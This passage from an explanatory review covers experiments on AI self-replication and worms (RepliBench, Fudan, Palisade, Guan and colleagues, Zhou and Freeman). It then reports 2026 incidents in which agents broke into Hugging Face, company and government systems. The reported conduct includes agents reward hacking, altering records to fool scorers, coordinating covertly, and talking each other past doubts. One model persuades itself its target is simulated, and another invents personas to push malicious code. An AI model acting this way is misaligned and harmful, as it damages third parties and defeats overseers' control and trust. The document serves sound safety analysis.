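| Llama 3.1 (8b) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nine of the 21 variants launched a copy in at least 90% of trials, but 14 never completed the task. The largest Qwen 2.5 model, for example, repeatedly added copies to a service that kept shrinking. These results, from a different team and a quite different test, fit AISI's finding that models are worse at keeping access to machines than at the earlier stages.

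The columns on overshooting are harder to interpret. Under the threat of termination, both Claude models went from never making too many copies to doing so in most trials. Liu and colleagues say that threats to a model's survival fundamentally change its behaviour. But making extra copies is a natural response when something keeps deleting them, and a human engineer might do the same, so the change does not necessarily mean that the threat made the models reckless. At the least, the restraint that these models showed in 2025 was specific to the situation they were tested in.

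Neither experiment tested escape. The agents had permission to run the cluster, and adding copies when demand rises is a routine part of running an online service. The cluster's software also did much of the work of making a copy. For models that companies keep private, such as Claude and GPT-4o, making a copy took even less work, because the copies held no weights and still sent their requests to the company. Anthropic or OpenAI could have cut off all of these copies. Because of this difference, a Claude model's 100% doesn't measure the same thing as a Qwen model's 100%. The laboratory acknowledges that the difference makes the comparison with open-weight models unfair, and that it accessed DeepSeek's models through an outside service too.

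The models are also old by now. Liu and colleagues used newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in other parts of their report, but their self-replication results cover only models from 2024 to mid-2025.

### What a failure or a pass can show

UK AISI designed RepliBench partly to support what it calls an "inability-based safety case", an argument that a model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. Failing a test of one necessary skill is much stronger evidence for that argument than passing is against it.

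An invented example shows how failing a test of one necessary skill can be stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose testers initially put the chance that a model can self-proliferate at 30%. Suppose also that a model that can self-proliferate would pass the test 95% of the time, and that one that can't would pass 50% of the time, since many models have the skill but lack others they would need. If the model fails, the testers should lower their estimate to about 4%, but if it passes, they should raise it only to about 45%.

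Now suppose that a quarter of the runs that would have passed end in a refusal instead. A pass is still equally strong evidence that the model can self-proliferate. But after a failure, the chance that it can is now 16%, four times as high as before, because the model may have refused. Anything else that makes a capable model fail also raises this chance, so an argument from inability is only as strong as the testers' efforts to get the model to succeed.

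Poor scaffolding can make a capable model fail as well. AISI reports that in late 2024, the best scaffolding from outside developers raised average success on a software-engineering benchmark by almost 40% over a basic agent. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no cases of models reasoning about deliberately doing badly, though in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and behaved differently. The search could only find intentions that a model had written down.

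Some of these skills may not always be necessary. An open-weight model with some human help could spread without stealing its own weights or passing an identity check. In that case, the RepliBench results are reassuring only because models had trouble getting copies running and keeping them running. Models get better at both as they improve at ordinary software work, so these are the 2025 tests that most need repeating on current models.

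AISI says that even a perfect RepliBench score would not mean that a model could self-replicate, or that it would try to without being told. The tasks are simplified versions of the real ones, and a model that does each task in a fresh environment doesn't have to deal with the effects of its earlier mistakes. For example, the small models that Zhou and Freeman tested could do many of the steps separately but made errors when they had to combine them.

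## Experiments on the whole copying sequence

Several teams have had models attempt the whole copying sequence, counting a run as a success only if a working copy ends up on another machine. Researchers at Fudan University published the earliest of the four main experiments in March 2025, as *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, added a break-in to the sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) followed a month later and describes an agent left to spread through an isolated network for a week at a time. In October Zhou and Freeman published an experiment using small models and cheap household devices.

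Every team removed some of the barriers a model would meet outside a laboratory. They removed different ones, so success rates from different experiments can't be compared directly.

| Experiment | What had to end up running | What the researchers supplied | Barriers they removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University | The same model and its scaffolding | Login details, the model's own weights and code, scripts for starting it | No break-in; the second machine had suitable chips |
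| Palisade | A model and scaffolding: its own for open-weight models, another model's for closed ones | The name of the machine to attack, the files to copy | One easy weakness per machine, no defences; suitable chips |
| Guan and colleagues | The agent, plus its model where a machine had suitable chips | Ready-made copying tools, reference material on security | A weakness on every machine; no antivirus, intrusion detection or active firewall |
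| Zhou and Freeman (eight-machine test) | A separate, smaller model | A server to run the model directing the copying | No login on any machine |

### Copying onto a machine the model could already use

The Fudan team built 32 agents, each with the same scaffolding and a different open-weight model, and told each one to replicate itself onto a second machine. They chose open-weight models mainly because an agent that runs on a company's service can't copy the model behind it. An agent succeeded if both the model and the scaffolding were running on the second machine and responded to requests. Each agent had ten tries, with a time limit of 40 minutes or two hours depending on the model's size.

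Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once. The agents built on a version of Mistral Large (123 billion parameters) and on Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) each succeeded in seven of ten tries. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, small enough for a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three. With only ten tries, seven successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to replicate more often, with a correlation of 0.69.

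The usual objection to this study is that the researchers gave the models much of what they needed. The instructions contained the login details, and the weights and code were in one folder with scripts for starting the model. An ordinary computer virus can also copy a folder and run a script.

The researchers left some work for the agents. The second machine lacked necessary software, the list of what to install was deliberately incomplete, and nobody told the agents what order to do things in. The agent built on Llama 3.3 got past about 90% of the obstacles it met. Twenty-one of the 32 agents never succeeded despite all the help, so the task wasn't trivial for models of that time. But the experiment showed only that some models could get a prepared package of software working on a machine they had permission to use, which is a narrower result than the paper's title suggests.

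The Fudan team contrasted this result with tests by Google and OpenAI, in which models completed only a few of the key steps, and suggested that the companies had not drawn out their models' full abilities. That may be right, but the tasks differed, and the ready-made scripts might explain the different results just as well.

The team also tested one model, the largest Qwen 2.5, in three harder situations. When the second machine was short of disk space, the agent deleted files there to make room. When told to stop anyone from ending its program, it arranged for the program to restart automatically. In the third situation, the researchers asked the agent to try to keep the system running through an upgrade. It read a notice that a new version would replace it and copied itself to another machine. The paper describes this as self-exfiltration without explicit instructions, but the request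 to keep the system running comes close to asking for a copy.

Getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine has since become much easier for small models. According to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, the 9-billion-parameter model in Zhou and Freeman's test on nine types of hardware was Qwen 3.5. It had to set up a different model, Llama 3.1, on machines ranging from a small hobbyist board to a gaming PC.

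Zhou and Freeman also let small models leave notes for later copies. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the first generation got a model running 45% of the time, and later generations reached up to 84%. The 84% is the best result, so it probably slightly overstates how well the method works. Even so, the improvement partly answers the objection that natural selection cannot act on exact copies. Copies that pass on notes can differ, and writing notes takes far less computing power than retraining.

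### Breaking in first

Each of Palisade's agents started on one server and had to break into a second without being given a login. The researchers had installed a web application with one easily exploited weakness on the second server. The agent then had to copy a model and its scaffolding there and start them. A run succeeded if the new copy responded to requests. The researchers acknowledge that a real web application would rarely offer such a direct route to control of the whole machine.

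| Model | Released by | Working copy, leaving out refusals | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
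| Qwen3.5-122B | Alibaba | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Alibaba | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Alibaba | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Alibaba | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The 6% score quoted in many summaries of this work is Claude Opus 4's. Qwen3.5-122B also scored 6% in a later part of the experiment, so the two results are easy to confuse.

Palisade's headline figures leave out runs in which the model refused. That is reasonable for a test of capability, but it matters a lot for GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time. Refusals were also erratic. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time against the first machine, never against the second and 78% of the time against the third.

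More importantly, the Claude and GPT models weren't copying themselves. They had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them Qwen3.5-122B's to install. The 81% is how often Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a vulnerable machine and left a less capable model running there. Palisade included the closed models to estimate how well open-weight ones might do once they catch up. Of the models in the table, only the Qwen models copied their own weights, and their best rate was 33%.

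Nearly all the improvement in the Claude models up to Claude Opus 4.6 came in the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but moved the weights across in only eight and got a working copy in two. Claude Opus 4.5 also took control every time and usually started the new model, but rarely got it to respond. AISI had also found in 2025 that the best models struggled to get copies running on new machines. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so on this task the difficulty largely disappeared in nine months.

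Security experts doubted that the results would carry over to real networks. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, from The Guardian, comparing many of the test environments to "soft jelly". He saw value in the research but thought the outcome might be far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Palisade mostly agrees with him in its list of limitations, and adds that the main bottleneck in the real world is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable chips. The experiment didn't test this because the agents already knew which machine to attack.

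### Spreading from machine to machine

One copy is a limited threat unless it can make more. Palisade tested this by telling a copy that Qwen3.5-122B had already made of itself to attack the next machine. The original model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first machine, and its copies succeeded in 9% against the second and 6% against the third. If each copy had only one try, all three steps would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. With unlimited tries and nobody watching, a copy that succeeds 9% of the time would need about 11 tries on average.

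Palisade also ran a continuous chain outside the laboratory set-up, on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine and left it alone. It copied its own weights to each of the other three in turn, exploiting a different weakness each time, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each machine already pointed to the next target. The run shows that a chain is possible, but it does not give a success rate. If the model succeeded on each machine 33% of the time, as it did in the main test, it would complete all three copies about 4% of the time.

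Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, built a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help. The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics chip. They tested it on a network of 33 machines of several kinds, built to imitate a company's. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm correctly identified a weakness on an average of 31.3 machines, took control of 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4. Some runs reached a seventh generation of copies.

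Individual attempts to take control of a machine succeeded only 44% of the time. The worm spread as far as it did because other copies kept retrying the machines where earlier attempts had failed, and failed attempts had no consequences because no defender was watching the network.

Copying succeeded more often, on 88% of the machines that the worm controlled, but only because the researchers had written tools for it. Without these tools, the agent kept making errors when it tried to install itself. The researchers therefore helped the agent with the stage at which Palisade's weaker models failed.

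Most of the copies had no model of their own either. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having suitable chips, and copies on the rest were designed to send their requests to one of those five. Such a copy resembles the agent that depends on a company's service, except that its model runs on a hijacked machine, so no company can cut it off. In the main runs, though, the model ran on the researchers' own chips for every copy. In a separate test, the worm managed to set up its model on a machine with a suitable chip in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers warn that the worm might spread more slowly if it began with only one machine able to run the model.

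The number of copies rose at a roughly constant rate at first, then levelled off as only the difficult machines remained. This growth was slower than the steady doubling that people usually fear. But 33 machines allow only about five doublings, so the experiment can't show what would happen on a large network.

In August 2026, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* judged the worm to be stronger evidence of autonomous adaptation than of covert operation. Guan and colleagues had deliberately not made it stealthy. According to the paper, ordinary measures such as dividing up the network, isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen logins and installing patches would still stop the worm from spreading.

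Zhou and Freeman used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices behind a firewall. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and, according to 量子位, seven in the other. It was the only open-weight model in the test to carry out all the steps in sequence.

GLM-5.2 was spreading a separate model with 8 billion parameters, and no trial produced a copy of GLM-5.2 itself. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) explains that GLM-5.2 stayed on another server because the imitation devices were too small to run it. Turning off that server would presumably have ended the spread. The devices also had no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper limit on what would happen in the real world.

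### Cheap devices and the forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman chose household devices because there is no single place from which someone could shut down a model running on them. To test whether such devices could run a useful model, they bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. They split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across the boxes because no one box had enough memory for it.

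It worked, at a speed of 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word, so 1,000 tokens took about 43 minutes. If an agent had to write 100,000 tokens (an invented figure) to plan and carry out one copy, it would need about three days at that speed. This fits the doubling time of days that the researchers expect.

Spreading to such boxes would give a model little computing power, but would make it harder to switch off. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices made up largely of these boxes, had more than two million at its peak. According to 量子位, Zhou and Freeman calculated that this many boxes could run about 133,000 copies of the model at once, but would together do only as much work as about 40 H100s, a type of data-centre chip. Palisade quotes prices of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s, so renting 40 would cost $100 to $160 an hour.

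A model small enough for a single cheap device is much less capable. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a 1-billion-parameter model on a home computer with 4 GB of memory, as much as one TV box has, and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. This was one person's evening experiment, but it illustrates why an AI replicating on household devices would probably have to spread a larger model over many of them, which would make it run slowly.

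Zhou and Freeman expect a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 on their test by the end of 2026 if small open-weight models keep improving at the rate they have been. They call this a rough estimate and add that small replicators carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after".

Palisade's results give the forecast some independent support. Qwen3.6-27B is below the 30-billion-parameter limit, and by May 2026 it was already breaking into a server and copying its own weights there in a third of runs. However, both the original machine and the target server had a powerful data-centre chip, and Palisade had divided the work between two agents so that neither had to keep track of everything. Palisade also tested two generations of Qwen with 35 billion parameters. The older one produced a working copy in none of 25 runs, and the newer one in 4 of 31. The improvement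 fits the forecast, but a difference this small could be chance.

Also, if a small model matched GLM-5.2 in this test, that would not show that it could spread across TV boxes. GLM-5.2 directed the copying from a server. A small model running on TV boxes would have to do the same work at a fraction of a token per second, and would need to control about 15 boxes before it had even one independent copy. The forecast's deadline is the end of December 2026, and the most direct check would be to repeat the eight-machine test with the small models available by then.

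### The comparison with ordinary worms

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, was among the harshest critics of the Anthropic study. According to Nolan, he objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the instructions told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no login. "Stop confusing speculative scenarios with demonstrated capabilities," he wrote. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register's Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more sympathetic and took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

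Kurtzer is right about the set-up, but Zhou and Freeman had disclosed its main limits themselves. They also wrote, in a line Saxton quotes, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The disagreement is over how much weight to give a forecast based on simplified tests. The forecast could still be correct, but the tests alone are not strong evidence that a small model could get into devices their owners had secured.

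Another criticism, made by Bonifacic (2026) in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, is that the threat is less novel than it seems because self-spreading software is old. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days, and NotPetya later did more than $10 billion of damage, both without a language model. An AI worm is also at a disadvantage to an ordinary worm, which needs no special chips and can run on almost anything it infects. Palisade's largest model had about 119 GB of weights, which were slow to move and could attract attention, and each replication took 30 to 60 minutes.

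The reply is that a model can adapt. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop it by repairing the weaknesses those attacks use. Zhou and Freeman argue that an AI replicator could work out unfamiliar devices for itself, and they offer their test on nine types of hardware as evidence. But that test involved getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine, a problem ordinary worms don't have.

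Guan and colleagues have better evidence, because their worm had to adapt to get in. It faced many different weaknesses, including careless settings for which no ready-made attack existed. Three machines had weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended, and the worm took control of them in 41 of 67 attempts. Here too the researchers helped it, by supplying published information about those weaknesses. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary worm can carry a large library of attacks, but argue that it can't reinterpret ambiguous evidence or devise a new approach partway through.

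How much this matters depends partly on how quickly people install patches. WannaCry spread even though a patch for the weakness it used had been available for months, which suggests that an attacker often doesn't need a language model. An adaptive worm would be a greater danger to organisations that patch within weeks, because it could use a new weakness within days of its publication.

The experts interviewed about Palisade's work for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate known techniques than about an AI acting on its own. Some of the help given in these experiments is realistic for that threat, because a criminal could also supply the copying tools and the order to spread. But a criminal couldn't supply a network with a weakness on every machine and nobody defending it.

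## Agents that acted outside their tests in 2026

In the copying experiments, researchers told the models to spread. In several incidents that came to light from July 2026 onwards, agents broke into real organisations' systems, or tried to, without being asked to target those organisations. All of these incidents happened while a company or institute was training or testing models. They show what agents do on real networks, which the experiments could not. But nobody set them up as tests of self-proliferation, so they provide a lot of evidence about some parts of it and almost none about others.

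### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, and meant them to work alone and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it in under a week. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

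Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The others ran without the usual safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. Because most of the 700 agents were instances of one model reading the same messages, they didn't make 700 independent decisions.

Before they attacked Hugging Face, and within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, which led them to expect that an automated scorer would also check whether they had found the flag in the permitted way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the flags were found, and the agents could have got full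 marks by submitting the ones they had.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private collections of code and some private data. They took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for the attack. They also kept files in an account belonging to a user of another company. OpenAI started to uncover this activity only after agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters on 19 July.

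METR believes the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger budget, and the second agent then sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances because the results would help the others. But agents also wasted a lot of effort by overwriting each other's work and ignoring requests to stop. Tests such as RepliBench mostly give one agent one task, so they could underestimate what many agents would manage together.

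The incident also offers some evidence on persistence, because information and access outlasted the agents that had obtained them. Agents had first left each other notes during training in May. OpenAI wiped that earlier board in early July while repairing the service it was on, without understanding what the board was for. Agents had a new one running the day after testing resumed. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found access that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights.

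Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR could not establish why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Every agent depended on OpenAI's machines to run, so it stopped when its run ended, but a copy running on someone else's computer would have survived.

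### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the incident: cheating, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

OpenAI traces the cheating to training. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, but an agent can earn the reward in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often during a training run that contributed to the research model.

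OpenAI trains models to share work through an official tool, and it thinks this training also led them to communicate without authorisation when the tool was switched off. Over the same training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to attack in the required way. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident, 93% came from those 198. For its size, the unsolved set therefore came up about 47 times as often as the rest:

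(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

That doesn't prove that the agents cheated because their tasks were impossible. Agents also became more likely to join the board the more they reasoned, and an agent with an unsolvable task has more reason to keep working. The two explanations are hard to separate, but either would be a reason to give agents an acceptable way to stop.

Agents could talk one another out of their doubts. One that was considering running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems wrote in its reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left, but METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before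 the attack joined in.

OpenAI stresses that the agents lacked the protections it gives its products. In production, a model runs inside particular software and has standing instructions, including some to stay within bounds. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that the production set-up could reduce these attacks more than 100-fold.

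This result is encouraging but preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't say in its summary which model it tested. The company had also locked away the research model behind most of the attack. Even a 100-fold cut may not be enough when a company runs so many agents. If, for example, 1,000 agents in a large batch would attack outside systems without the production set-up, about 10 would still do so with it. In July it took only one agent to find the login details that opened the way into Hugging Face. The cut might be larger in practice, because agents that join only when others persuade them would meet fewer agents trying to persuade them.

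### What the outside investigators could check

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI said it had not redacted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The team's scope was narrow. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material came from the last week of that period. This left out most of what happened during training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own cluster. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the team also didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or how far the attackers got into the systems they broke into. The team couldn't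 ask the research model new questions either. Their report is therefore good evidence of how the agents organised themselves and what reasons they gave, but it can't confirm OpenAI's account of how the behaviour arose in training.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

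A more unusual limitation is that the records were far too long for three people to read, so the team gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model made mistakes that the team sometimes took a while to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model was lying, but thinks it might not have noticed if it had been.

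The two reports also seem to conflict on whether the agents managed to falsify records. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR found at least 96 records, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had misrepresented what it did. All of these were small, obvious trials. The agents' stated aim was nearly always to fool the scorer, and they seldom seemed interested in deceiving people. But a record that an agent can alter for one reader is less reliable for every other reader, so METR's finding is more worrying.

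### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports on 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. These runs affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

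Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In fact, the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, so the models didn't have to get past any barrier to reach the internet. In each case, their task was to break into a fictional target and find a flag. When the models came across real systems, they mostly took them for part of the exercise.

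Three models reacted differently to signs that a target was real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs, all against one company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In every run it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on. It reached several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation. It published malicious software, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.
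- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic sees a possible trend towards better behaviour in newer models, but warns that three incidents under different conditions aren't a controlled comparison. They aren't enough to establish a trend, and the research model stopped only after it had broken in.

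The Mythos 5 run bears most directly on self-proliferation, because the model needed a phone number, which usually costs money, to open an account. It failed at obtaining resources, one of UK AISI's four abilities, because none of the several ways it tried to get the money worked. It then found a free way to open the account without a number. An identity check like those banks use might have been harder to avoid. The 15 systems also show how quickly software can spread once it is public, although what spread was a small malicious program and no part of Claude.

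### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI also had an incident in the last week of July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a test in which seven models had to break into a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI says that this was not a sandbox escape, and that no agent tried to break out or attack AISI's systems.

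In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it, and that avoiding it depended on somebody being alert.

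Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3%. The rate for Mythos 5 is not directly comparable with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Every agent in AISI's test had open internet access and a hard task, and AISI counted failed attempts. Anthropic's figure covers a much wider range of tests and includes only successful break-ins. Most of AISI's 19 actions also belong to one long effort by a single agent.

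AISI's explanation resembles OpenAI's. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe it couldn't be solved within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks can't be the whole cause. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed their safety training made this unnecessary. It can't yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real.

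OpenAI lists this as one of several incidents in which its models reached the internet during tests run by outsiders, and says that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use.

One agent in AISI's tests left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using the accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts, although AISI had not connected the agents to each other. This resembles the OpenAI case, but it happened at a different organisation and the agents ran mostly on another company's model. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes a further case, in which OpenAI's agents wrote thousands of messages on a public website. Leaving material for other agents is therefore not limited to one test or one developer.

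### Government websites

The incidents described so far all happened in hacking tests, where a model has been told to attack something, unlike the cases that OpenAI disclosed in September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologises and admits that in June, during internal training and evaluation, its models accessed Australian government websites in ways "they were not authorised to".

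The best-known case involved a portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026), an OpenAI agent breached the portal on 18 June while researching public spending on medicines. The portal contained private information, but *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agents did not access anybody's medical records. OpenAI found the breaches in August and told the government in September, through a general email address (Gibson, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026).

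US government websites were also involved. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, quotes New York Times reporting that OpenAI's systems had fairly mundane jobs collecting data and turned to hacking when they had trouble getting it from websites. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the activity it had reviewed so far was routine research, and that its models often use government sites as authoritative sources.

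The damage seems to have been small. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Australian prime minister's department, considers the breach less significant for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about the country's preparedness, and expects more such incidents. For judging AI models, though, these cases may matter more than the attack on Hugging Face, because people give agents tasks like looking up a country's spending on medicine every day. A hacking test with safeguards removed is a special situation, which companies can make safer by isolating it better.

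Nobody outside the companies knows how common such behaviour is. Higgins also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Some of these incidents came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the total is not a count of break-ins.

### How the cases compare with self-proliferation

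The table compares the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI cases with the 2023 definition, based on accounts that the three organisations and METR published. It leaves out the government website cases because they were about breaking into other people's systems, which the 2023 list counts as a separate capability, cyber-offence.

| Part of the 2023 definition | OpenAI's agents (Hugging Face) | Claude models (Anthropic's tests) | Agents in AISI's test |
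|---|---|---|---|
| Getting out of the local environment | Yes, past controls meant to stop them | Reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake | No; AISI allowed internet access |
| Exploiting limits in monitoring | Altered some records of their actions, mainly to fool a scorer | None described | Disguised earlier activity from outsiders |
| Earning money | None described | One run tried to get money and failed | None described |
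| Obtaining computing power | Used other people's machines as a base for the attack | None described, though malicious code ran on 15 outside systems | None described |
| Running other AI systems | Directed agents that OpenAI had already started | None described | None described, though later agents reused an earlier one's accounts |
| Moving its own weights or code out of the developer's control | None described | No, according to Anthropic | None described |

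The OpenAI agents did the most, and they come closest to the definition in the first row. They escaped by using previously unknown flaws to get past several controls. In the middle rows, they did something similar to what the definition describes, but with existing resources. They directed hundreds of other agents that they had not started and did not pay for. They also used outside machines to relay requests and run commands, while the models stayed where they were.

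None of the three organisations reports that an agent took a model's weights or left an independent copy running. Anthropic says most explicitly that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of the incidents. In its summary, OpenAI mentions stolen login details and private data but no stolen weights, and it doesn't say outright whether agents could have reached any. This matters because the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. METR and Redwood Research can't settle the question because the extent of the break-in was outside their scope.

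The absence of copies is weak evidence that the models couldn't have made them. All of these agents were trying to finish a task, and a stolen copy of their own weights would not have helped. OpenAI's agents also already had plenty of computing power and other agents. Palisade's experiments had already shown that less capable models could break into a vulnerable server and get a model running there when told to. In July, agents broke into much better defended systems without being told to. No incident has yet involved an agent breaking into such a system uninstructed and then getting a model running there.

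In some ways the Hugging Face case is closer to a rogue deployment than to an escape. OpenAI had started the agents itself, but for more than a week hundreds of them used its machines for a joint project of their own that the people responsible for the tests didn't know about. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the METR and Redwood investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and suggests that it might be the last warning shot. OpenAI has also called it one.

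### The dispute over "rogue"

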